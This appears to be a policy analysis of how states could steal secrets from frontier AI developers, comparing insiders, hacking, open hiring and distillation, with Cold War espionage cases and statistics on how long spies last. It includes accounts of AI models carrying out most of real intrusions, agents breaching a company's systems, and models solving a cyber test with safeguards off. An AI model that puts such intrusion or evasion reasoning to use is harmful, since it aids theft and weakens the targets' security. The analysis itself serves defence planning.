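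The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The database received about 8,600 items in an average year, which works out to more than a million euros per item. Relatively few items produced the gains, so the typical one must have been worth far less than that average.

### Lost research and the one-megabit chip

Espionage replaced some of East Germany's own research. When an industry received more stolen information, its patent applications fell significantly, according to OODA Loop, which quotes Meyersson as saying, "It's not a strategy to become a world leader." Fewer patents need not mean waste, since a company that copies a process has nothing new to patent and can put its engineers on other work. The harm comes later, if those engineers remain dependent on stolen information.

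Copying worked well for early computers. By 1970, East German specialists had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western machines, including the IBM 360. Three years later the state manufacturer Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year.

The one-megabit memory chip was much harder. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples. The database shows three relevant deliveries between May and September 1988, including a sample chip and the technology for making it. The main material therefore arrived about a year and a half or more after the request, and met it only in part. The company still had to learn to make the chip, while Western manufacturers kept improving theirs.

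A 1985 American assessment of Soviet copying, discussed below, explains why each new generation of chips was harder to imitate. Engineers had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and then master the processing steps. A stolen sample helps with the connections but reveals little about the processing. The assessment predicted that the increasing difficulty would widen the Soviet Union's gap with the West.

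According to the draft, West German productivity in electronics was about five times East Germany's in 1989, and would have been between six and seven times as high without espionage. These are draft figures, so only their general size is useful. They suggest that an industry can benefit a lot from stolen technology and still be far behind.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this a success. Kristie Macrakis, who worked from the Stasi's files, judged the programme a failure because the secrecy it required clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success when all the information it supplied is counted. The two judgements use different standards. East Germany didn't come close to its leaders' goal of becoming a world leader in computing, but its industry would probably have been less productive without the spies.

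### How unequal the sources were

The technical database identifies 2,968 sources. The average source supplied 52.3 items over a whole career, but the median was only 4. The most prolific source sent 5,344 items but worked at East Germany's embassy in Washington, and so was presumably not an insider at any technology company. The number of items is therefore a poor guide to what a recruited employee can provide.

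The quality of what spies delivered was just as unequal. In a 2024 talk at the Hoover Institution, the economist Milan Quentel presented unfinished work with Glitz and Sekou Keita on about 8,000 East German spies and 365,000 items, including political and military reports. The service graded each item and rated 14 per cent high. The best 5 per cent of spies supplied around 60 to 70 per cent of the high-value information, so the average spy in that group supplied roughly 28 to 44 times as much of it as the average spy outside the group.

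An intelligence service has reasons to overrate its own material. But the productivity study also found that a few high-quality items drove the gains, which gives the grades some independent support.

Access explains part of the difference. Spies supplied more and better information after moving to a new employer. Experience also mattered. Among spies who lasted at least 15 years, the quality of their information rose quickly in the first two years and then levelled off. About three-quarters of that early rise came from switching to subjects the service valued more.

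One of the least valuable spies was a secretary in a West German public library who photocopied books that anyone there could read. Quentel also described a systems engineer at IBM in Essen, one of two spies credited with starting East Germany's computer industry. He saved an estimated 12 million euros or so a year in research costs. A sponsor that had recruited both would get nearly all the value from the engineer.

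### The Soviet Union's list of requirements

East German spies also collected technology for the Soviet Union, which ran a larger collection system. Much of what is publicly known about that system comes from the Farewell documents, which the KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov passed to French intelligence in the early 1980s. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) gives detailed figures without naming their source, and probably drew on the same documents.

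Engineers at design bureaus in 12 defense industries first asked for particular Western documents or equipment. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw all Soviet weapons development, turned their requests into a list. The commission set priorities, allotted money and assigned each requirement to one or more collectors, including the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence), East European services and several civilian bodies. In the late 1970s, for example, it set aside more than 50,000 rubles, or about $140,000, for documents on the US space shuttle's control system.

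By the early 1980s, the commission was issuing more than 3,500 requirements a year. Collectors met about a third of them in full or in part, and the rest stayed on the list. From 1976 to 1980, collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements, but Soviet officials judged only 5 to 10 per cent of these, or roughly 175 to 350, to be the most significant for military research. The effort brought in more than 400,000 technical documents and 30,000 pieces of equipment. The industries used about a fifth of the documents and half of the equipment to improve their projects.

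| | All requirements met | Most significant acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Number, 1976–80 | Over 3,500 | About 175 to 350 |
| Share from intelligence services | 60 to 70 per cent | About 90 per cent |

The intelligence services therefore supplied a larger share of the best material than of the total. But their share also includes equipment that officers bought through intermediaries and openly available papers that they collected, and the figures do not separate these from secrets that recruited insiders handed over.

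The claimed savings in research costs were 1.4 billion rubles over the five years. In one of the best cases, documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved about five years of development and the equivalent of $55 million. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings to make themselves look useful, but it thought these figures were conservative because they left out capital costs. The Pentagon also had a reason to prefer large numbers, because it wanted tighter export controls.

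The commission reserved about half a billion rubles a year for acquisitions, or 2.5 billion over five years, which is more than the savings it claimed. These figures are not enough to calculate the programme's return, because the commission may not have spent the whole reserve and the savings figure covers only part of what it acquired. But they do suggest that the Soviet government cared more about better weapons than about lower research bills.

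The same assessment concluded that, despite the shorter research phases, the Soviet Union still took about as long to field an advanced weapon, but the weapon was more sophisticated. It also found that Western material changed the technical approach of only about a hundred projects a year, out of several thousand that benefited in some way. Any claim that a stolen secret "saved five years" therefore calls for caution, because it may have saved five years on one component while something else delayed the whole project.

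### Adolf Tolkachev and the $2 billion estimate

The best-known attempt to put a price on one source in place concerns Adolf Tolkachev, who designed radar systems at a research institute in Moscow. He gave the CIA documents on Soviet aircraft, missiles and radars from 1978 until his arrest in 1985, and was executed in 1986.

The US Air Force estimated in mid-1980 that Tolkachev's information had saved roughly $2 billion in research and development, according to the CIA's review of David Hoffman's book *The Billion Dollar Spy*. The Washington Times (2015) reports that Gus Hathaway, a CIA officer who had handled Tolkachev, requested the estimate and that the reply was "somewhere in the neighborhood of $2 billion".

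That wording does not suggest a careful audit. Hathaway had also pressed a reluctant CIA headquarters to accept Tolkachev, so he had a reason to favor a high figure. No calculation appears to be public, and any such figure depends on what the Air Force would have spent without the information, which nobody could observe.

The information was still probably very valuable. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) describes several assessments by the people who used it. Military specialists said in May 1979 that it had saved them up to five years of research and development. That December, the Defense Department reported that it had led the Air Force to completely reverse direction on a multimillion-dollar electronics package for a new fighter. The reversal is stronger evidence than the praise, because the Air Force would not have made that decision lightly. An early military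 review also found that Tolkachev's reports agreed with satellite imagery and intercepted communications.

Royden was still a CIA officer when he wrote the article from the agency's own files, and the CIA had good reason to celebrate the case. But Keeler's *Verifying Tolkachev* also describes checks led by a US military officer, and puts the procurement saving at more than a billion dollars. This may overlap with the Air Force's figure, so the two should not be added. The Air Force also made its estimate only two years into the case, when much of Tolkachev's material was still to come. A saving on the order of a billion dollars seems plausible, but these sources don't seem to support a more exact figure.

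The United States saved this money by learning what it would have to fight against and dropping work that would not have helped, not by copying Soviet radars. In that respect, Tolkachev's reports resembled knowledge of a rival's research direction more than a stolen recipe. In a July 1980 memorandum, the CIA judged that the information would keep its value for at least eight to ten years even if the Soviet Union discovered the spying, because designing and deploying replacements would take that long.

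Translation briefly limited how much of his material the CIA could use. In March 1980 its translators were so far behind that clearing the backlog would have taken 11 people seven or eight weeks.

### What carries over to AI developers

Yields from sources at AI developers would probably also be unequal, because AI techniques differ greatly in value. A sponsor with only a few sources therefore cannot count on an average yield from them. Suppose one source in 20 is outstanding and the sponsor cannot tell in advance which. With five sources, it has a 23 per cent chance of having at least one outstanding one (1 − 0.95^5), and it needs 14 to raise that chance above 50 per cent. A sponsor that knows who has access to what would need fewer.

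The same pattern suggests that an AI developer could prevent most of the loss by protecting a small number of secrets very well. The developer would have to know which secrets those are, but this is not hopeless, since the Stasi's evaluators, advised by engineers, had some success at grading information after it arrived.

The recipient's ability mattered in all these cases, and it should matter at least as much in AI. East German industries gained more when they were already close to the frontier, and Soviet industries did not use most of the documents they received.

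The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports that Glitz and Meyersson think their findings still apply, especially to countries with strong central governments such as China and Russia. They accept that a planned economy under a trade embargo differs from a modern one and that spying has changed. The differences seem even larger for AI.

One difference is that AI methods probably lose their value faster. The East German study measured productivity over the three years after information arrived. If the computing power needed for a given language-model performance keeps halving every eight months, as it did up to 2023, it will fall by a factor of about 23 in three years (2^4.5). A method that took that long to put into use would probably be worth little by then. Even the two years that East German spies needed to learn what their service wanted would be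 a long time at an AI company. Nothing an AI insider could deliver would obviously stay valuable for eight to ten years, as Tolkachev's information did, except perhaps knowledge of data centres or other things that are slow to rebuild.

Another difference is how much a sponsor can learn without spies. East Germany had little access to Western trade, and the library secretary's photocopies had some value only because the books were not available there. A Chinese AI laboratory can read published papers the day they appear and download many models, so East Germany's total gain probably overstates what espionage would add in AI. This difference shrinks when leading developers publish less, as OpenAI did with the method behind o1.

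Computing power is harder for an insider to supply than documents were for a Cold War spy. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, Soviet buyers acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, mostly through diverted trade, to use with the designs their spies collected. An employee of an AI developer might explain a training method that needs 50,000 chips but could not supply them.

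## How likely is exposure, and how does the risk limit what a source delivers?

A state-recruited insider might last from a few weeks to well over a decade. Among known American spies who began after 1989 and passed something on, a quarter lasted at least five years. That figure excludes spies who were never caught, so a typical source probably lasts longer than the public record suggests. The risk of exposure also limits what a source delivers while undetected, because a cautious sponsor asks for less.

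### How long known spies lasted

The best figures come from *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the US Defense Department. Herbig used published sources on 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences and grouped them by the year they began.

| | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
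| Lasted less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Lasted 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Lasted 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Part of the decline in long spying careers, which Herbig welcomed as good news for counter-espionage, must come from the data ending in 2015. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and someone who began in 2005 and was still spying in 2015 does not appear at all.

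The most recent group also contains few state-recruited insiders. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 of its members, while friends or relatives recruited 11 and another 39 volunteered. Volunteers have to find a buyer, and the apparent buyer may be an undercover FBI agent. Brian Orr, a computer engineer who had worked at a US Air Force laboratory, sold data on a military satellite network for $5,000 to an undercover agent he thought represented China. The share of the whole group stopped before passing anything is therefore probably higher than the share among recruits.

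A newer dataset, from Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2025), covers 164 publicly disclosed attempts to steal business secrets from US firms for foreign beneficiaries, by hacking as well as through insiders. The information reached a beneficiary in 126 cases, or 77 per cent. The true success rate is probably higher, since a failed attempt is more likely to become public than a successful one that nobody noticed. The paper gives no average duration, but some cases went on for years and others were single events.

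Research has found that prosecutions under the US Economic Espionage Act were biased against ethnically Chinese defendants. People of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants from 1997 to 2008 and 52 per cent from 2009 to 2015. The known cases therefore partly reflect whom investigators chose to look at.

European data have the same gap. The Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of espionage between 2008 and 2024. *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex* (Nordic Defence Sector) reports that the researchers suspect many more cases. Some European spies operated for years. *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin’s spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024) reports that Viacheslav Morozov, a professor of political theory in Estonia, spied for Moscow for 14 years.

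### An estimate that includes spies nobody caught

East Germany's surviving files allow a rough estimate of how long sources served, including those who were never detected. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection from the Stasi archive, the foreign intelligence service had about 1,550 informants in West Germany in 1989 and an estimated 6,000 over 40 years, or an average of 150 new ones a year. If the total had always been about 1,550, the average informant would have served for roughly ten years (1,550 / 150).

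But the service grew from 12 staff to more than 3,000, so it presumably had far fewer informants in its early decades. If the number of informants averaged half the 1989 figure, the average informant served for about five years. Many of them collected political or military information, and some will have stopped for reasons other than exposure. Even so, an average of five to ten years is longer than most spying careers in Herbig's data, as one would expect if spies who were caught had shorter careers than those who were not.

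### How the risk accumulates

Suppose a source has the same probability *h* of exposure every month. The chance of going *n* months without exposure is then (1 − *h*)^*n*, and the average time until exposure is 1/*h* months. The two values of *h* below are illustrations.

| | *h* = 1% a month | *h* = 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Average duration | 100 months | 20 months |
| Chance of lasting 1 year | 89% | 54% |
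| Chance of lasting 3 years | 70% | 16% |
| Chance of lasting 5 years | 55% | 5% |

A constant exposure risk of 2.3 per cent a month fits the known cases fairly well. At that rate, 76 per cent of spies would last at least a year and 25 per cent at least five years, with an average of about 43 months. Of the 48 people in Herbig's most recent group who passed information, 71 per cent lasted at least a year and 25 per cent at least five. The real monthly risk is presumably lower, because the data leave out spies who were never caught.

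In practice the risk changes from month to month, depending on what the source does and on other people's mistakes and suspicions. Surveillance and tips accounted for roughly three-fifths of the known methods of detection in each of Herbig's groups. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the 2024 study of weight security, said there was a lot of evidence that somebody close to a compromised employee usually suspects it. If better reporting of such suspicions raised the monthly risk from 1 to 2 per cent, the average source would last 50 months instead of 100.

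Investigators can suspect a spy long before an arrest. In January 2023 a Stockholm court convicted two brothers who had spied for Russia for ten years, according to the Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (2023). The Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Comment from the prosecutors on verdict concerning gross espionage* shows that the investigation began in 2017 but police did not detain the men until late 2021. An AI company that suspected an employee would have to decide whether to cut off their access, which would stop the loss but might warn them.

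### One large theft or years of conversation

James Fondren, a retired US Air Force officer, shows how slowly a source can deliver. Between 1997 and 2008 he wrote 30 papers for a Chinese contact, about one every four and a half months, at $800 to $1,500 each. For most of that time he worked at the US Pacific Command's liaison office in Washington. Prosecutors called the papers thinly disguised versions of classified reports. He earned at most $45,000 in total for giving his contact a steady supply of information on American thinking about China and Taiwan.

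A sponsor could instead ask a source to steal everything at once. If the theft were certain to end the source's usefulness, it would have to be worth more than all the conversations it ruled out. At a 1 per cent monthly risk of exposure, a source who talks once a month would manage about 100 conversations on average, and at 5 per cent only about 20. A sponsor that expects to lose its source soon therefore has more reason to attempt one large theft. A developer that gets better at catching spies also needs to make bulk copying hard, or it may encourage sponsors to attempt the larger theft.

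The choice depends on which asset the sponsor wants:

- Model weights require a bulk theft. A sponsor that wants the next model too needs the source to survive the first one.
- Algorithmic insights suit conversation if they are short and a bulk theft if they are mostly code.
- Research direction suits a long-lasting source best, because the developer keeps changing its plans and the sponsor keeps needing news of them.

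Fast progress makes a source who keeps delivering more attractive relative to a single theft. Kao and Tadepalli found that firms lost the most revenue after espionage in industries that spend relatively little on research, probably because technology there stays useful for longer. Frontier AI is at the other extreme, so most of what a sponsor took in one theft would soon be out of date.

Keeping a source safe also reduces the information the sponsor gets. Glitz and Meyersson attribute the low output of most East German technical sources partly to the Stasi's caution in handling them and partly to the difficulty most of them had in reaching anything relevant.

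Some intelligence services now accept losing agents quickly. In bb.lv's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026), Elina Elveborg Lindskog, a co-author of the Swedish study, describes "disposable spies" who do a single task, often for money and sometimes without knowing who it is for. This approach seems less suitable for spying on AI developers, because a sponsor would struggle to replace an employee with rare access.

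### What exposure costs the insider

Someone who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in a US prison and a $5 million fine. Actual sentences are often much shorter. In Herbig's most recent group, 42 per cent received less than five years, while a third received ten years or more, including four life sentences. Most of those cases involved national security information, which courts may treat more severely than a company's secrets. Sentences also depend heavily on proof of intent to help a government. Linwei Ding, convicted of theft without such proof, received just under a year. Lifhits (2024) argues that the US sentencing guidelines do not yet reflect the harm caused by people who steal secrets for use abroad.

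The rewards have usually been small. Herbig had payment data for 50 people in the most recent group, and 34 of them received nothing. Only three received $100,000 or more, and none received $1 million. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid spies never passed anything, and another quarter acted out of loyalty to a cause or another country. In the Swedish case, one brother received a life sentence. The court found that he had handled cash worth almost $50,000, probably payment from Russia, according to International Business Times' *Swedish Intel Agent Gets Life For Spying For Russia*.

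### Do high pay and easy job changes protect AI companies?

High pay should make bribery more expensive, because a well-paid employee has more to lose. Suppose an engineer would forfeit $5 million in unvested stock if exposed. At a risk of 1 per cent a month, the chance of exposure within two years is 21 per cent, so the expected loss is about $1.1 million before counting prison or lost future earnings. Only four of the 172 spies for whom Herbig had payment data received as much as $1 million.

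But a state could afford that. RAND's level 4 attackers have up to $10 million for an operation, and Nevo valued the weights of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. High pay probably protects a company better against criminals and small competitors than against a government that badly wants its secrets.

A high salary also does little against other motives. Money was the main motive for 37 per cent of Herbig's most recent group, down from 63 per cent in the 1980s, and divided loyalties were the main motive for almost as many. Others acted mainly from resentment at work or a wish to please someone. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo added that some governments threaten employees' relatives, and high pay offers no protection against that.

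Nevo also doubted that any head of a frontier developer could name 50 employees and be at least 98 per cent certain of each that they would not steal the weights. If each of the 50 had a 2 per cent chance of stealing them, the chance that none would is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. The calculation shows why companies should limit access, but the result depends heavily on the 2 per cent, which is a judgement about trust and not a measured rate. If each person's chance were 0.1 per cent, the chance of any theft would be about 5 per cent.

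Easy job changes could also help either the employer or the recruiter. An unhappy researcher who can get another good job within weeks has less reason to take revenge on an employer. But a new job can also be the reward for a theft. David Lee, a technical director at the American paint company Valspar, downloaded trade secrets after accepting a vice-president's post at a Japanese competitor's office in Shanghai. Investigators arrested him before he could deliver them. Kao and Tadepalli consider this combination of downloading, money and a job in China typical of many cases, although Lee's intended recipient was a company rather than a state.

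State programmes that offer such jobs can be a route to recruitment, and *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) highlights China's Thousand Talents programme. More than 7,000 people had joined it by 2018, but it features in several of the 164 cases that Kao and Tadepalli collected. Even allowing for undetected theft, membership alone is weak evidence that someone is a spy.

Job changes also shorten a source's access. If employees stay for two years on average, about 4.2 per cent leave each month. With a 1 per cent monthly risk of exposure as well, the average source would keep access for just under 20 months, compared with 100 months if exposure were the only risk. Resignation would then end access far more often than exposure. The sponsor could ask a source to stay, but might then have to replace the money the source gives up by turning down much better offers.

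### What exposure costs the sponsor

If a source is exposed, the sponsor loses that source and may lose others connected to them. Fondren passed his papers through Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who had also cultivated Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. US prosecutors charged Kuo and Bergersen in 2008 and indicted Fondren in 2009.

Exposure should also lead the victim to tighten its security, but the evidence for this is weak. Kao and Tadepalli found that firms were no less likely to patent with inventors in China after an espionage case. The number of Asian scientists at these firms fell by about 50 per cent within five years, compared with 30 per cent for other scientists. They think the difference arose mainly because the Asian scientists had better opportunities elsewhere, since employee reviews showed no decline in how inclusive the firms seemed. Patents and staff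 numbers do not show whether a firm restricted access to its files, which an AI developer would probably do first.

Diplomatic consequences are harder to attribute to any one source. European countries have expelled more than 500 Russian diplomats, according to Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar quoted in Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. Røseth says this has made it harder for Russia to work under diplomatic cover, so it relies on other methods. The expulsions happened during a much wider conflict over Ukraine, so they are weak evidence of what a government would face for recruiting one engineer.

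Trade measures could hurt the recruiting state more. The United States has already sanctioned companies and funds over the Google theft without proving that a government was behind it. If investigators proved that a state had recruited someone at a frontier developer, Washington might further restrict that state's access to advanced chips or its citizens' access to American laboratories. A government that depends on either could lose more than the source was worth, though no public case has tested this.

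### When the sponsor gets bad information

A source can also mislead the sponsor. A source who is paid per report, as Fondren was, has a reason to exaggerate or invent material when there is nothing new. Honest sources make mistakes too, like the laser scientists who misunderstood which parts of their own machine mattered. The developer or its government may also have discovered the source and taken control of what they pass on.

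The last of these may have been common during the Cold War. Glitz and Meyersson cite a Stasi general's boast that about 90 per cent of Western intelligence sources in East Germany were double agents working for the Stasi. The general had every reason to exaggerate, but even a share several times smaller would be alarming.

Intelligence services try to guard against this by grading their sources. The Stasi gave about two-thirds of its technical sources its top grade, "reliable", and rated nearly all the rest "trustworthy". With so few sources outside those two grades, the ratings can't have helped the Stasi much to identify sources who might be wrong or under someone else's control.

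An AI laboratory can check some material itself. It can run stolen weights to measure the model's performance, and it can often try a reported technique on a small model first. A claim that an experiment failed is harder to check, because the sponsor may have to repeat the experiment it hoped to avoid. Reports about a developer's plans may be impossible to confirm until the developer acts on them.

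Doubt about a source therefore reduces the value of research direction most. Suppose a tip would save a laboratory three months if true, but lead it to waste six months on a dead end if false. Acting on the tip saves time on average only if the probability *p* that it is true exceeds two-thirds, since 3*p* must be greater than 6(1 − *p*). A sponsor that is 60 per cent confident should test the tip before acting on it, and the test would use up some of the three months.

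## What could a state obtain by hacking, hiring or querying the model instead?

A government can get part of what an insider offers by hacking the developer's computers or openly hiring its researchers. It can also question the developer's model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Each approach leaves gaps that a recruited insider could fill, although cheaper hacking is narrowing some of them.

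| Route | What it yields | What it misses | Risk to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Messages, documents and code on connected systems; possibly weights | Whatever nobody wrote down | The company notices and closes the way in |
| Open hiring | Skill and memories of past work, full time | Anything the old employer learns later | Low, unless the hire brings secrets and the old employer sues |
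| Distillation | Some of a released model's abilities | Weights, methods, plans and unreleased models | The company closes the accounts |

### What intruders have reached at AI developers

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because no customer data had been lost and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

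An employee forum is a good place to learn about research direction, so this intruder may have obtained some of what a talkative insider could have passed on. The public learned of the breach more than a year later, so the list of known intrusions is probably incomplete, like the list of known recruits.

A more recent intrusion began as an authorised test. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and personnel management. Cathedral's draft report listed salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced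 models among the material the agents reached.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to the company's account in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

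The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral sells security tools, so it has a reason to make the finding sound alarming, and Anthropic has a reason to play it down. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. An unnamed US official told the same newspaper that if such a new company could do this, China might not be far behind (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

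Cathedral says it minimized its access to data. A hostile government would have copied whatever it could and tried harder to avoid the alarms. It might have learned a good deal about Anthropic's research direction from the transcripts and Slack messages.

Another breach began outside the developer. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, unauthorised users got access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted, partly by using information from a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that also handles data for AI developers. Mercor's attackers had exploited an earlier compromise of LiteLLM, a software tool, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data.

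The Mythos users could apparently run the model, but that gave them much less than a copy of its weights would have. Four terabytes, however, is comparable to the size of a frontier model's weights, so if the figure is right, a file's size alone does not protect it from theft.

### How cheap hacking has become

AI models can now carry out most of an intrusion. In November 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators*, the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, and people stepped in only occasionally.

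A year later, models could complete a harder attack with no human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The results below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

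| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost was also well below the $1,000 budget that RAND gave its least capable level of attacker in 2024. These costs cover only the use of the model, and an attacker would also need some staff and equipment. Still, RAND's budgets probably overstate what many intrusions now cost.

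Some conditions made the test easier than an attack on a real company. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The safeguards might not hinder a government that had a capable model of its own. The lack of defenders seems more important, since an attack lasting 15 hours gives an alert security team time to respond. Anthropic noticed some of Cathedral's activity and shut Cathedral out the same day.

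Some targets also remain too hard for the models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the company's hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. These figures do not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed less than half the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy.

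As Chowdhary notes, Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked real organisations, not just artificial networks, in three incidents during the company's own testing.

### Does cheaper hacking make an insider less valuable?

An insider is less valuable as a source of anything stored on a computer that outsiders can reach. A state has little reason to risk a rare source to get a planning document if an AI agent can steal it for a few hundred dollars. AI also makes large amounts of stolen data easier to use. A team of analysts might once have needed months, or an insider's help, to find the important messages among a million stolen ones, but a model can search and summarise them quickly.

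The insider still has an advantage when the useful information was never stored on a computer. A message may record that a team dropped a training method without mentioning that the team's manager wanted the chips for something else. A state that read only the message could wrongly conclude that the method had failed. The insider can explain what happened and answer follow-up questions later.

Better computer security could make an insider more valuable. AI models also help companies find and fix flaws, and a developer worried about easier hacking may move its weights and most sensitive research onto isolated machines. This would block much of the access remote attackers had but leave some employees with access. Easier hacking therefore probably reduces an insider's relative value most at companies with weak security. At a company that has responded with strong security, an insider may be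 the only practical way to reach some secrets.

A company that discovers an intrusion can close the way in, but the attacker can easily look for another, usually from abroad. A recruit who is exposed may be imprisoned and could reveal what the sponsor asked for. A sponsor able to do both would therefore usually try hacking first and use a recruit for what hacking could not supply.

### Hiring researchers openly

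A Chinese laboratory can also offer an American company's researchers jobs. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind who had spent about 17 years at Google, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead fundamental research on its AI models. In December 2025 Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Both moves were public, and nothing about them suggests that either man took secrets.

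The law makes it fairly easy for researchers to change employers. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who leaves may use general skill and experience but may not disclose the old employer's trade secrets. The two are hard to separate in AI research. Someone who has watched a certain kind of experiment fail will probably avoid it in the next job, and a court could not easily tell whether they are using a trade secret or general experience.

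A company may lose information to a competitor that interviews its employee but never hires them, because a candidate who wants a job has a reason to describe recent work in detail. Apple sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that recruitment itself had drawn out secrets, though that case involves no foreign government.

Someone hired openly can work full time beside the new laboratory's engineers, like the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen, and the laboratory does not have to worry about the hire being exposed.

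A researcher hired away from the developer lacks current knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that what the researcher knows loses half its value every eight months. It would keep 35 per cent of its value after one year (0.5^1.5) and 12.5 per cent after two (0.5^3), averaging about 42 per cent over the two years. A source who stayed at the developer would keep learning its new methods and plans.

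Some employers delay departing staff from joining competitors so that their knowledge goes out of date first. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used noncompete agreements to keep some British staff from working for competitors for up to a year. On the same assumption, a year's wait would remove about two-thirds of the value of what they knew, but it would reduce their general skill much less.

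Hiring someone also alerts their old employer, which knows who left, roughly what they knew and where they went, and can respond by changing a plan or speeding up a release. It cannot respond this way to a source it does not know about. Secrecy therefore matters most for research direction, which a company can change once it knows a rival has learned it, and less for skill, which the company cannot take back.

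A recruited insider therefore adds the most for a laboratory that already has skilled staff, as the leading Chinese developers do, and wants to know what a rival discovered last month.

### Training on a model's answers

In distillation, the sponsor trains a "student" model to produce answers similar to those a "teacher" model gives to many questions. This requires no access to the developer's staff or internal systems. Developers routinely distill their own models because it gives a small model some of the abilities of a large one at low cost.

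DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how effective the method can be. The company trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to generate. The resulting model scored 73 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam. A Qwen model of the same size scored 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

But DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of R1's reasoning. An outsider querying OpenAI's models gets the answer and at most a summary of the chain of thought, which is probably less useful for training.

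American developers have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee.

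Anthropic based these attributions largely on its own records, which outsiders cannot check. DeepSeek's earlier explanation of how OpenAI's answers got into its training data does not address the alleged Claude accounts.

Distillation from Claude probably mattered more to some of these companies than to others. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distill R1 into smaller models, so they probably contributed little to its models' abilities. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges could have contributed much more.

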